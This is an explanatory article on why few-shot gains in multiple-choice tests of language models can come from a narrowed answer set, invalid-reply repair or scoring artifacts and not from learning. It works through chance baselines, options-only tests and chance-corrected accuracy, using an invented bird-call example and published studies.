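# Chance baselines and shrinking answer sets in few-shot multiple-choice tests of language models

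## How a few-shot score can rise without learning

A multiple-choice test of a language model is a list of questions, each with a set of possible answers, one of which is correct. A short program marks the model's replies. A language model is a program that continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. The prompt is all the text the model receives for one question, usually an instruction, the question, the possible answers and a cue such as "Answer:".

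The multiple-choice format comes from school exams. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) trace it to MCTest, a 2013 collection of 660 children's stories with four answers to each question, and attribute its spread largely to easy marking. MMLU, one of the best-known multiple-choice tests, has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects. Ordinary users rarely make requests that resemble this format (about 7% in one collection of real conversations), so the score is mostly a proxy for abilities that are harder to mark.

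Researchers often put a few solved questions, called examples, demonstrations or shots, in the prompt before the real one. A few-shot prompt has a few examples, and a zero-shot prompt has none. In *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) explain that examples can clarify the task for a model that has not been trained to follow instructions and may not work it out from a short prompt. Examples often raise scores too. "In-context learning" usually means any change in a model's answers that the examples cause while its weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same. The name is slightly misleading, because a score can rise for reasons that few people would call learning.

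### Answers and how a program marks them

In many tests, each question comes with its own answers, called options. A physics question might offer four quantities, and the law question after it four rulings. In a classification test, all the questions share one fixed list of answers, called labels. TREC, for instance, asks which of six categories a question belongs to: Abbreviation, Entity, Description, Human, Location or Numeric. *Easier to Judge than to Find* (2026) runs TREC with a prompt that names the six categories, gives one solved question for each in random order, and ends with the new question and the word "Category:". The answer set is all the answers a model may give to a question, so it consists of six labels in TREC and four options in the physics example.

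When all questions share a fixed list of answers, every example shows an answer that could also be right for the test question. The link is weaker when each question has its own options, but it remains. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), models that predict the answer from the question scored 5 to 16 points lower when the examples had random English words as answers than when they had randomly assigned real answers. The gap appeared even in tests without a fixed list. The suggested reason is that the options in such a test still resemble one another, like the bolts and screws in one science test.

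There are two common ways to read off an answer. A program can let the model write a reply and search it for a letter or a label. Or it can skip the writing and compare probabilities. For a possible answer made of tokens a₁, a₂, a₃ and so on, after a prompt x, the program adds up

log P(a₁ | x) + log P(a₂ | x, a₁) + log P(a₃ | x, a₁, a₂) + …

and takes the answer with the highest total. Each further token lowers the sum, which favours short answers, so testers often divide by the number of characters or compare only the letters A to D. Either way a question counts 1 if the chosen answer is right and 0 if not, and accuracy is the average. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), testers mostly compare probabilities during a model's initial training and mark written replies afterwards.

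A model's score can depend heavily on how the script finds the answer letter in its output. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (2026) examined thirteen released scripts for one benchmark and found that eleven kept the last matching letter in a reply while two kept the first. That choice changed one reasoning model's score by 9.5 points. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found a much larger gap. The same model on the same MMLU questions scored between 75.2% and 77.2% under three compatible set-ups, but 21.1% under a fourth, which looked for the answer letter at the first position after a chat template (the wrapper text that marks whose turn it is). Blind guessing among four options gives 25%, so a reader who saw only the fourth score would have concluded that the model knew nothing.

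### What counts as learning

The chance level is the expected accuracy of a guesser who knows nothing about the question. Examples in the prompt can raise a model's score by raising the chance level, and a useful definition of learning has to exclude that effect. Learning here therefore means that the examples help the model tell the right answer from the wrong ones more reliably while the set of possible answers stays the same.

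The condition about the answer set is needed because a model may not use all the answers offered. Its effective answer set is the answers it still chooses among after reading the prompt, and coverage is the probability that this set contains the right answer. If the set shrinks while coverage stays high, a random guess from it is more likely to be right.

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) come close to this definition in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, which splits the few-shot gain into three parts. The first comes from replies that previously fell outside the permitted labels. The second comes from replies that previously had the right idea but were worded in a way the marking program didn't recognize. The third, which they call discrimination, counts only replies that were valid both with and without examples. It is the number that went from wrong to right, minus the number that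 went from right to wrong, divided by the total number of questions. On nine classification datasets, with five randomly chosen examples, discrimination contributed least and was the least stable part. It was negative for every model they ran in hate-speech detection and in tests with more than two categories. The models date from 2023 and are very weak by present standards, so the proportions may well not carry over to newer ones.

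Other researchers use "learning" more broadly. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) argues that any task where earlier context non-trivially improves later predictions involves a kind of in-context learning, including working out what a pronoun refers to. Narrowing the choice of answers would easily qualify under that definition. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) argues that in-context learning meets the mathematical definition of learning, but finds in experiments that it generalises poorly to unseen tasks.

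*AudioICL-Bench* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition of learning. It separates task recognition, where examples cue an ability the model already had, from task learning, where the model infers a new rule from the examples alone. Better discrimination could come from either, so a model can meet the looser definition used here through task recognition alone.

### The bird-call test

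In this invented example, a tester has 200 written descriptions of bird calls ("a thin rising whistle, three times, then a dry rattle") and a list of ten species. Zero-shot, the model names the right species for 24 descriptions, or 12%. When the tester adds four solved examples, each of a different species, to every prompt, the model gets 60 right, or 30%. This increase alone does not show that the model learned to recognise bird calls from the four examples.

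However, the tester picked the examples separately for each question and always included an example of the correct species. The tester may have done this because it seems unfair to ask about a bird when the prompt has shown nothing like it. The prompt still lists all ten species and doesn't say that the correct one is always among the examples. But a model that tends to repeat labels from its examples will name one of the four species in them anyway. A program that ignored the description and printed one of those four at random would average 50 correct answers.

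| | Zero-shot | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers out of 200 | 24 (12%) | 60 (30%) |
| Species to guess among | 10 | 4 |
| Expected from guessing | 20 (10%) | 50 (25%) |
| Margin over guessing | 4 (2 points) | 10 (5 points) |

So 15 of the 18 points can be explained without learning. The other three points, or six questions, could be due to learning or luck. This assumes that the model answers only with the four species. If its wrong answers still ranged over all ten, 25% would be the wrong baseline, and a score of 30% would be much stronger evidence of learning.

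Long and colleagues' method would not detect the problem. If every reply in both conditions was a valid species name, the method would count the entire net gain of 36 correct answers as discrimination, because the number of permitted labels stays at ten.

*Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models* (2025) tested a model on classifying animal recordings with zero, one and five examples per class, and found no consistent gain from adding examples. Every class appeared among the examples, so they could not narrow the choice as they do in the invented test. This is only one model, though, and it may have failed to benefit for other reasons.

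A rise like the one in the bird-call test has several possible explanations besides learning, and more than one can be at work:

- The examples leave fewer answers to guess among.
- Without examples the model gives invalid answers, such as a species that is not on the list, and with them it gives valid ones.
- The zero-shot marking is faulty, and the few-shot prompt happens to put the answer where the program looks for it.
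- The examples give away a pattern in the answer key, for instance that the right species always comes last of the four.
- The examples shift the model's response bias, its tendency to give some answers more often whatever the question, towards answers that are right more often.
- The tester tried many sets of examples and reported the best, which flatters even a guesser: Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, calculate that the best of ten random guessers on 100 two-answer questions averages 57.5%.
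- The rise is luck, which 200 questions do not rule out for a difference of a few points.

Answer options can also leak information without any examples. Raman and colleagues cite a simple decision tree that reached almost 80% on the benchmark TruthfulQA without reading the questions. Such a leak would raise zero-shot and few-shot scores alike, so it does not by itself explain a rise from one to the other, but it does mean that a model can beat chance using the options alone.

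### Why the difference matters

People use few-shot tests to measure what a model can learn from its prompt without retraining. Chen and colleagues give the example of a field researcher who defines a new category of bird call with a handful of recordings. Outside the test, the right species may not be among those shown. If the four species were drawn at random from the ten, they would include the right one only 40% of the time, and a guess among the four would be right 0.4 × 25% = 10% of the time, the same as a guess among all ten. A gain that came from narrowing the choices to four would disappear, and the model would still assign every other bird to one of those four species.

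AudioICL-Bench uses tasks that a model should not be able to solve without examples, and concludes that "any significant performance gain is therefore attributable to rule induction". In one task, the model hears a clip with one to eight drum-like hits and must work out from the examples that the label is the number of hits. Qwen3-Omni, the strongest model overall, scored 0.3% with no examples, 43.0% with one and 68.3% with five, where chance is 12.5%. The conclusion holds up well here, since even a guesser who had narrowed the eight counts to two would average only 50%. But some of the gain may not come from inducing the rule. The score with no examples is far below chance, probably because the zero-shot prompt never asks for a number, and a model that learned only to answer with a number from one to eight would gain about 12 points.

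In a second published case, much of the rise in accuracy came from narrowing the answer set. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) arranges the names of 16 fruits on a four-by-four grid that the model never sees. The prompt gives a random walk over the grid as a list of neighbouring fruits, followed by six pairs that show where a move of two steps to the right leads. It then asks where the same move leads from a seventh fruit. Each few-shot example is a whole solved puzzle with the fruits rearranged. Accuracy rose with the number of solved puzzles, as it would if the model were learning to use a map.

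But a model can rule out most answers without a map. On this grid the move always runs from the left half to the right half, and no two fruits lead to the same place, so none of the 13 fruits in the six pairs and the question can be the answer. A guess among the three remaining fruits is right a third of the time instead of one time in sixteen. The zero-shot prompt also contains the six pairs, but the models' answers fell among those three fruits more often when the prompt included more solved puzzles. Matsutani and colleagues also measured how often an answer was right given that it was one of the three. With examples, that rate was above one third and higher than in the zero-shot condition, modestly for Llama-3.2-3B and substantially for larger models. They conclude that elimination accounts for the improvement "in large part", though not for all of it.

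They also shuffled the random walk, which removes the information about which fruits are neighbours. Three Qwen3 models with 4 to 14 billion parameters did nearly as well as before, so most of their few-shot accuracy cannot have depended on the map. Three stronger commercial models did clearly worse with the shuffled walk. One of them, GPT-6.1-Terra, scored above 80% with 32 solved puzzles and the walk intact, compared with the roughly 33% that elimination and a guess would give on the four-by-four grid.

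## Working out what guessing would score

Whether 60 right answers out of 200 is a good result depends on how many a guesser would get. In the bird-call test, a guesser could get 20 or 50 right, depending on what information the guesser has. Some baselines need only the answer key, while others need another run of the model with part of the prompt removed or swapped.

### Baselines from the answer key

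If every question has K possible answers and the guesser picks evenly among them, the expected accuracy is 1/K, or 25% for four options and 10% for ten. This holds for any answer key. Even if the right answer to every four-option question is A, a guesser who picks A a quarter of the time is right a quarter of the time. The 1/K baseline is right for a guesser with no information about the key. It also fits any test in which a program shuffles each question's options, because then even a model that always answers A has an expected accuracy of no more than 1/K.

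When the number of options (K) varies, the chance level is the mean of 1/K over all the questions. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, used 3,842 exam questions, of which 20 had three options and the rest four, so chance was 25.04%, almost the same as if every question had four. Varying the number of options can matter much more. If half the questions have two options and half have ten, the mean of 1/K is 30%, but dividing one by the average number of options, six, gives 17%, which would make a pure guesser look skilled. Mixing several kinds of question in an exam also affects the chance level. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (2026) puts chance on a set of Vietnamese exams between 19.75% in mathematics, where a guesser scores nothing on a large part of the exam, and 27.25% in five other subjects.

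A guesser who knows which answer is most common can score higher than even guessing by always giving that answer. This strategy scores the largest pⱼ, where pⱼ is the share of questions whose right answer is j. For example, if a test has four labels that are right for 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the questions, always giving the most common label scores 70%, while even guessing scores 25%. This is the baseline to use whenever the model could work out which answer is most common, and solved examples in the prompt may well reveal it.

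The same strategy works when each question has its own options, if the guesser chooses by position or wording. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, examined 11,990 four-option questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Always answering A scores 28.9%, and always picking the option with the most words scores 30.1%. Mantha's version picks whichever option was most often correct in a separate set of training questions, and scores 28.1%. This is slightly fairer, since a real guesser cannot count the answers in the test key.

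A guesser can instead pick answers at random, giving each one as often as it is correct in the test. The expected score is then the sum of the squared shares, Σ pⱼ². For the four labels above, that is 0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01, or 52%. This baseline suits a model that copies labels at the rate they appear in its examples, if the examples are a fair sample of the test.

Few models follow any of these strategies exactly, so it is often better to use the model's own habits. If qⱼ is the share of its replies that are j, then replies with those shares but no connection to the questions would score

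Σ qⱼ pⱼ

on average. Ovcharov used this to explain a suspicious result. With the questions hidden, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on 8,128 of the Ukrainian questions, clearly above 25%. But it answered A 92% of the time, and A was right for 29% of the questions. Its habit alone was worth 28.7%, which leaves half a point.

If each of the ten species in the bird-call test is the correct answer equally often, every formula here gives 10%, whichever species the model guesses most. This is a good reason to balance an answer key. But the formulas use only totals over the whole test, so they can't show that the correct species is always among the four in that prompt's examples.

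### Running the model without the question

An options-only test can find clues that counting baselines miss. The tester deletes the question, keeps the options and the request for an answer, and marks the replies against the usual key. A score clearly above the counting baselines means the options contain information about which one is right.

A prompt with options but no question looks odd, and a model trained as a chat assistant may refuse to answer it. Cao, Pan and colleagues (2026) left chat models out of *Does Question Really Matter?* for this reason. A shuffled-question test avoids this problem by pairing each set of options with a question from elsewhere in the test. Mantha did this in 44 runs of small models that compare a question with each option separately. Accuracy fell to between 22.7% and 26.7%, from as much as 56.1% with the proper questions, so the models had depended on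 the question. But these models cannot compare the options with one another, and a language model that reads all four together might still find a pattern. A wrong question can also pull a model towards an option that happens to sound related, so the score may be lower than in an options-only test.

In a test with one fixed list of labels, removing the question from a zero-shot prompt leaves the same text every time, so the result shows little except which label the model tends to choose. Removing the question is much more useful when the prompt includes examples. Suppose the bird-call tester deletes each description but keeps the four examples chosen for it. A model that repeats one of the four species would still get about 50 of the 200 right, which would show the tester that the examples give away part of the answer. Swapping descriptions between prompts, while leaving each prompt's examples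 and answer key in place, tests for the same problem.

### What options-only tests have found

In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) tested four open models on ARC (school science), MMLU and HellaSwag, where the task is to pick the sensible continuation of a short text. They removed the questions from both the test items and the 5 to 25 solved examples in each prompt. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and test, accuracy was significantly higher than always giving the most common answer would score. Llama 2 had the largest margin, 33 points, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag. People wrote HellaSwag's right answers and a model wrote the wrong ones, so a difference in style may have helped Llama 2 tell them apart.

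Those models are very weak by present standards, but the effect persists in better ones. Raman and colleagues tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks and let them reason in writing about the options before answering. Most beat random guessing, and the worst reasoning model did better than the best non-reasoning one. Qwen3-32B did best, at 13 points above guessing. The researchers also replaced one option in each question with "No other option is correct", which was sometimes the right answer. This cut the reasoning models' lead over the others from 12.6 points to 5.3, so much of their advantage had apparently come from seeing the real answer among the options.

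Questions that models can answer from the options alone are hard to filter out. With the questions hidden, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% on the Ukrainian exam. Ovcharov removed every question that Haiku could usually answer this way, which left 8,128, but GPT-5.6 still answered 51.5% of those correctly without seeing the question. Of 18 models that took no part in the filtering, four scored between 8 and 27 points above what their habits of favoring certain answer positions would score, and the rest were within about 3 points of that baseline. On LEXam, another law exam, the same method found no leak, because its options are mostly pointers such as "i and iii" that mean nothing without the question.

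Ovcharov also separates position habits from content by putting the right answer in each of the four positions in turn. If a model's choice doesn't depend on what the options say, its four accuracies add up to 100%, however strongly it favors some positions, so their average is exactly 25%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 12.2% with the right answer first and 65.0% with it last, so it strongly preferred the last position. Its average across the four positions was about 36%, so it was also using the content.

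Researchers disagree about how models answer correctly from the options alone. Cao and colleagues, who tested 17 open models on six benchmarks, think the main cause is contamination, meaning that the test questions were in the training data. Shuffling the options barely changed the scores, but replacing the wrong options with wrong options from other questions changed them a lot. Qwen2-72B, for example, fell from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU. They then trained Llama 2 7B on questions from 15 MMLU subjects. Its options-only accuracy rose from 30.8% to 63.1% on those subjects, but only from 27.7% to 36.5% on 15 others.

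This is good evidence that contamination can produce high options-only scores, but weaker evidence that it explains the scores of released models, because replacing the wrong options also removes any sensible relation among the four options. On the Ukrainian exam, Ovcharov looked for signs of memorization by hiding a wrong option and asking the model to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro reproduced the option almost word for word in 8.6% of cases, but it was no better at answering those questions blind.

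Another explanation is that the model infers the question from the options. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, read the written reasoning of models that had only the options. In ARC cases where a model tried to infer the question, its guess matched the real one 83% of the time when its answer was right and 9% of the time when it was wrong. GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC without any questions. Inferring a question and then answering it takes some of the knowledge the test is meant to measure, so calling this cheating seems harsh. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, counted a question as having a shortcut only if models could answer it from the options without inferring the original question. On TruthfulQA, this requirement cut the share of questions with a shortcut from 83% to 6%.

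Even if the options leak clues to the answers, multiple-choice tests may still put models in the right order. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, built 820 questions in pairs. Both questions in a pair have the same two options but opposite right answers, so a model that ignores the question cannot beat 50%. They ranked 12 models on this set and on the ordinary questions it came from. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, was 0.88 with five examples and 0.91 with ten. This means that only about four of the 66 pairs of models changed places with five examples, and about three with ten. *BenchMarker* reports that removing questions with shortcuts left the order of ten newer models unchanged.

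The reply is convincing for rankings, at least on tests where all the models benefit about equally. They clearly did not on the Ukrainian exam, although GPT-5.6 also came first when the questions were visible. But a stable ranking does not help much in judging whether one model learned from its examples, because that depends on the size of its score. The tester also cannot simply subtract the options-only score from the full score because, as Balepur and Rudinger point out, a model that can answer without the question may still use it when it is there.

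It is more useful to run the options-only prompt both with and without examples. If examples raise the options-only score about as much as they raise the full-prompt score, they have probably taught the model something about the options and little about the questions.

### How far luck can carry a guesser

All these baselines are averages, and a guesser can be lucky. If a guesser has the same probability p of being right on each of n questions, and the guesses are independent, the number of right answers X follows a binomial distribution:

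P(X = x) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n questions the guesser gets right. The mean is np and the standard deviation is √(np(1 − p)). To find how likely a guesser is to do at least as well as the model, one adds up the probabilities from the model's score to n. For the bird-call test, this gives:

| Run | Right answers | Guessing among | Expected | Standard deviation | Chance of doing at least as well |
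|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 24 | 10 species | 20 | 4.2 | 20% |
| Four examples | 60 | 10 species | 20 | 4.2 | about 4 in 10¹⁵ |
| Four examples | 60 | 4 species | 50 | 6.1 | 6% |

Someone guessing could easily get the zero-shot score. The few-shot score is practically impossible for someone guessing among ten species, but someone guessing among four would match or beat it about 6% of the time, or once in 16 tries. The conclusion therefore depends almost entirely on which kind of guessing the tester compares the model with. Under the common 5% convention, 60 right answers are just too few to rule out guessing among four, while 61 would be enough, so the tester shouldn't give the cutoff much weight. The 6% is the probability of scoring this high if the model was guessing among four, not the probability that it was guessing. A tester who tries several sets of examples and reports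 the best result should require a higher score to rule out guessing.

Repeated attempts at the same question can fail to be independent without anyone noticing. Ovcharov gave Haiku each Ukrainian question eight times without its text, with the options in random order. A guesser would get all eight right with probability 0.25⁸, or about 1.5 in 100,000, so the expected number of such cases among 11,990 questions is 0.2. There were 1,419. But sometimes the same order came up twice and the model repeated its answer, so there were only about seven separate attempts per question. That raises the expected number to 0.7, which is still far below 1,419, but the correction could matter if the observed count were closer to chance.

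### Correcting a score for guessing

Accuracies from tests with different numbers of options are hard to compare, since 30% is poor with four options and fairly good with ten. The usual correction assumes that a model either knows the answer to a question or guesses evenly among all K possibilities. If it knows a share k of the answers, it gets those right, plus one in K of the rest:

a = k + (1 − k)/K

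Solving for k gives the chance-corrected accuracy:

k = (a − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

Guessing then scores 0 and answering everything correctly scores 1. With K = 10, the few-shot bird-call score of 30% becomes (0.30 − 0.10)/0.90 = 0.22, which would mean the model knows about 44 of the 200 birds and guesses another 16 correctly. With K = 4, it becomes (0.30 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.07, which would mean the model knows about 13 and guesses another 47 correctly. The zero-shot score of 12% becomes 0.02 with K = 10.

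School exams sometimes build the same correction into the marking. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) compares several such schemes on 31 language models. In one, a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1/(K − 1) of a point, and a skipped question scores 0, so a blind guess scores 0 on average. If the model answers every question, its average mark equals its chance-corrected accuracy.

The correction removes the average effect of lucky guesses but not the luck in a particular score, and it increases the remaining noise. A score of 30% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.2 points. Dividing by 0.75 raises that to 4.3 points, so the true value behind the corrected score of 0.07 could easily be zero. Corrected scores can also be negative. The faulty MMLU set-up that scored 21.1% would get −0.05, which is better read as a sign of a fault than as a measure of knowledge.

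If the answer key is uneven or the model strongly favors some answers, 1/K is the wrong amount to subtract for guessing. Replacing it with Σ qⱼ pⱼ gives Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between two raters. For Llama 3.1 8B's blind score of 29.2%, the ordinary correction gives 0.06, while kappa is less than 0.01.

A more serious problem is that models, like students, often know something about a question without knowing the answer. A model that can always rule out two of four options, but has no idea which of the other two is right, scores 50%. The formula then gives k = 0.33, as if the model knew a third of the answers, when it has only partial knowledge of every one. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger allowed for this when they showed a model one option at a time and asked whether it was correct. If the model accepted the right option and one other, they gave it half a point,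 since it would then have to guess between two. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026), which tested up to 35 options, also found that accuracy changes differently with the number of options from model to model, so the know-or-guess assumption cannot be exactly right for all of them.

This matters for the bird-call test because a model that rules out six of the ten species gets the same score whatever its reason. It might reject the six because the description mentions a dry rattle and those birds don't rattle, which is real knowledge of birds. Or it might reject them because they are missing from the examples. If it then guesses among the other four, it scores 25% in both cases, and the formula with K = 10 gives 0.17.

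### Comparing options with open answers

A tester can check the know-or-guess assumption by asking the same questions without any options. If A_FT is the accuracy on these free-text questions, a model that knows that share of the answers and guesses the rest should score A_FT + (1 − A_FT)/k with k options. (Here k is the number of options, as in Raman and colleagues' notation.) Their exploitation measure is the amount by which the actual score with options, A_MC, exceeds this prediction:

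E = (A_MC − 1/k) − A_FT · (k − 1)/k

Suppose a model gets 50% right in free text and 85% with four options. Knowing half the answers and guessing the rest would give 62.5%, so E = 0.85 − 0.625 = 0.225, or 22.5 extra right answers per 100 questions. The highest possible E falls as free-text accuracy rises, which makes strong models look less exploitative. OpenAI's o3 scored 77.34% in free text, so its E with four options would be only 0.17 even if it got every question right.

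Raman and colleagues found that models above roughly 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they could see the options while reasoning, and that nearly every model beat the know-or-guess prediction. "Exploitation" may be too strong a word for all of this, because recognising a right answer is easier than producing one, for people as well as models. Strict marking of free-text answers also raises E, and the marking in this study was fairly strict, since an answer with too many significant figures could count as wrong.

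Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, made a similar comparison on 670 calculation problems in atmospheric science. In one condition the model chose among four options. In the other it had to write a program that computed the answer, and the result counted as right if it was within 20% of the true value. (The main standard was 5%, but the looser one is kinder to the computed answers.) Their gap is the chance-corrected option score minus the computed score. With four options, E is simply three quarters of that gap:

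| Model | With options | Chance-corrected | Computed | Gap in points | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.5% | 92.7% | 61.9% | 30.8 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.1% | 73.5% | 53.0% | 20.5 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 88.1% | 84.1% | 45.8% | 38.3 | 0.29 |

Part of the gap came from mistakes in the answer key. Ran and colleagues found faults in 19 of the 67 problem templates, and without these the gap for the models they compared was 12 to 27 points. Having to write a program may explain some of the remaining gap for weak models, but probably not for strong ones, which did about equally well in code and in prose on another set of problems.

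The models' replies suggest that the remaining points came from a common strategy in which a model calculated a wrong value, saw that it was not among the options, and picked the nearest one. The model didn't know the answer, but it wasn't guessing evenly among the four options either. Chance correction removes only what blind guessing would earn, so the benefit of this strategy stays in the score.

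## Finding out why the zero-shot score is near chance

Guessing baselines can show that a zero-shot score is near chance, but not why. The bird-call model may have scored 12% because it knows almost nothing about birds, or because it knows a fair amount but something in the prompt or the marking hides this. In the second case, examples could raise the score a lot without teaching the model anything about birds.

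| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| The model lacks the ability. | Rule out the other causes, then try a few differently worded prompts. |
| It answers outside the answer set, or in a form the marking program misses. | Count the valid replies and read a sample of the invalid ones. |
| The prompt didn't show it the options. | List the options in the prompt and run the test again. |
| It gives one answer almost regardless of the question. | Count how often it gives each answer, and see what it answers when the question is blank. |

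No check directly proves that a model lacks an ability. Researchers can only infer this by ruling out the other explanations for a near-chance score, and the model might still score higher with a different prompt.

A score far below chance is more informative, because a model that lacks the ability should do about as well as a guesser. Ovcharov (2026), in *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems*, reports that Mistral 7B, with no examples, put 6.9% of 204 Ukrainian news texts into the right one of seven categories. Chance is 14.3%, and fewer than one guesser in 1,000 would do that badly. With examples, Mistral scored 54.4%. Invalid replies are a plausible cause of the low score, since Ovcharov excluded two of the other eleven models for invalid output. Always answering with a rare category would also produce a score that low. Until someone has read the zero-shot replies, the rise of 47.5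 points is weak evidence that Mistral learned from the examples.

### Replies that cannot count as right

A reply can only count as right if the marking program recognises it as one of the permitted answers. Suppose a guesser gives a valid reply a share v of the time, whatever the question, and then picks evenly among K answers. The expected score is

v × 1/K + (1 − v) × 0 = v/K

A model that guesses among K = 10 species and gives valid replies a fraction v = 0.6 of the time scores v/K, or 6%. If examples only make every reply valid, its score rises to 1/K, or 10%. Fixing the form of the answers cannot raise a guesser's score further, so a few-shot score well above 1/K needs another explanation.

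A model that knows something can gain much more from the same repair. If a share a of its valid replies are right, it scores v × a. In the experiments of Long and colleagues, Mistral 7B scored 6.0% zero-shot on TREC, where guessing among the six categories gives 16.7%. But only 9.4% of its replies were valid, and about 64% of those were right. A guesser with so few valid replies would have scored 1.6%, so the 6.0% was actually a sign of knowledge. (The 64% may not hold for the other questions, since Mistral may have given valid replies mainly to easy ones.)

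The same reasoning applies to the 24 right answers in the bird-call test. If all 200 replies named a listed species, guessing would give about 20 right answers. If only 120 did, it would give about 12, so 24 would be fairly good evidence that the model knows some birds.

Testers treat invalid replies in different ways. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) counts them as wrong, even for strong models such as Claude Opus 4.6. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) excludes them from the accuracy and reports the share of valid replies separately. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) calculates accuracy both ways, because a model may fail to answer some kinds of question more often than others. Mistral's accuracy on TREC is 6% if invalid replies count as wrong and 64% if they are excluded. Reporting only the 64% hides most of the effect of examples, and reporting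 only the 6% makes it look as if the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

### Splitting the gain into three parts

Long and colleagues designed their split of the few-shot gain to deal with this problem. They sort every reply into one of three classes:

- Out of space: the answer is not a permitted label. An example is "neutral" in a sentiment test that allows only "positive" and "negative", a reply that *ZeroTuning* (2025) also reports.
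- In space but out of format: the answer means a permitted label, but the program doesn't recognise the wording, such as "no-entailment" for "non-entailment".
- Valid: the program recognises the answer as a permitted label.

They then compare the replies to each question without and with examples. Let N be the number of questions. R(out → valid) counts the questions where the reply moved from out of space to valid and was right once it was valid. R(valid → out) counts those where a right answer became an out-of-space reply. With "misworded" for replies in space but out of format, the three parts are:

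Label space = [R(out → valid) − R(valid → out)] / N

Format = [R(misworded → valid) − R(valid → misworded)] / N

Discrimination = [number (wrong → right) − number (right → wrong)] / N

As before, discrimination covers only questions with valid replies both times. Each question whose mark changes is counted in exactly one formula, so the parts should add up to the total gain.

Suppose that 30 of the zero-shot replies in the bird-call test named birds not on the list, and another 10 gave Latin names that the program missed. With examples, all 200 replies are valid, and the replies to 9 of those 30 questions and 3 of those 10 are right. On the other 160 questions, the number of right answers rises by 24. Of the 18-point gain, 4.5 points then come from label space, 1.5 from format and 12 from discrimination.

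Long and colleagues ran this split on their nine datasets, which cover sentiment, inference between two sentences, paraphrases, hate speech and topics, and averaged the results over five random draws of five examples. They left Llama 2 out of the two hate-speech datasets because its safety training interfered with its answers. The average gains in percentage points were:

| Model | Label space | Format | Discrimination | Whole gain |
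|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 8.8 | 5.3 | 0.9 | 19.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Instruct | 6.3 | 5.5 | 0.4 | 14.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.7 | 1.6 | −1.8 | 8.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 10.8 | 2.8 | 0.1 | 17.0 |

Most of the gain came from label space and format. Discrimination had small effects on average, but individual results ranged from −16.6 points for ChatGPT on one hate-speech dataset to +9.5 on paraphrases. Examples changed many of ChatGPT's valid answers, but the net gain was small because 13% of them went from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. Putting wrong labels in the examples barely reduced the number of replies that became valid.

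The published parts don't always add up to the whole gain. For ChatGPT on the paraphrase dataset MRPC, they total 18.6 points, but the whole gain is 36.3, so some of the figures must be wrong or come from different runs. The main conclusion still holds. Even if discrimination accounted for all of the missing gain, it would average only 5.2 points for ChatGPT, against 14.0 for the other two parts together.

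Using the examples most similar to the test question instead of random ones improved discrimination. For Mistral, the net share of valid answers that changed from wrong to right rose from 0.4% to 4.7%. But similar examples often have the same label as the correct answer, and the models tended to follow the examples' labels, so the improvement is not clear evidence of learning either.

Long and colleagues also replaced the examples with a detailed instruction that listed the permitted labels. ChatGPT's average accuracy rose from 54.5% to 73.6% with the instruction, to 72.9% with examples and to 73.4% with both. GPT-3.5 Instruct and Mistral did about as well with the instruction as with examples, but Llama 2 did worse, scoring 63.2% with the instruction and 73.9% with examples. For the other three models, the examples seem to have provided little that a written instruction could not.

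### Whether newer models still need the repair

Strong chat models now rarely fail to give a readable answer. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) recovered an answer from 99.9% of about 102,000 replies by seven systems. It used a second language model to read the replies, so a simple script might have recovered fewer. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026), Gemini and GPT-4o-mini gave no unreadable answers in a topic-classification test, and examples helped them little. One example raised the F1 score (an accuracy measure from 0 to 1) of the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B from 0.525 to 0.865, which the study attributes to the format of its answers.

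Models can still fail to reproduce long label names exactly. *Zero-MELO* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models to identify micro-gestures, small movements such as pressing the lips, in video clips. The prompt listed the labels and told the models to copy them exactly. Gemini 2.5 Flash still put at least one inexact name among its top answers for 6.2% of the clips in one dataset.

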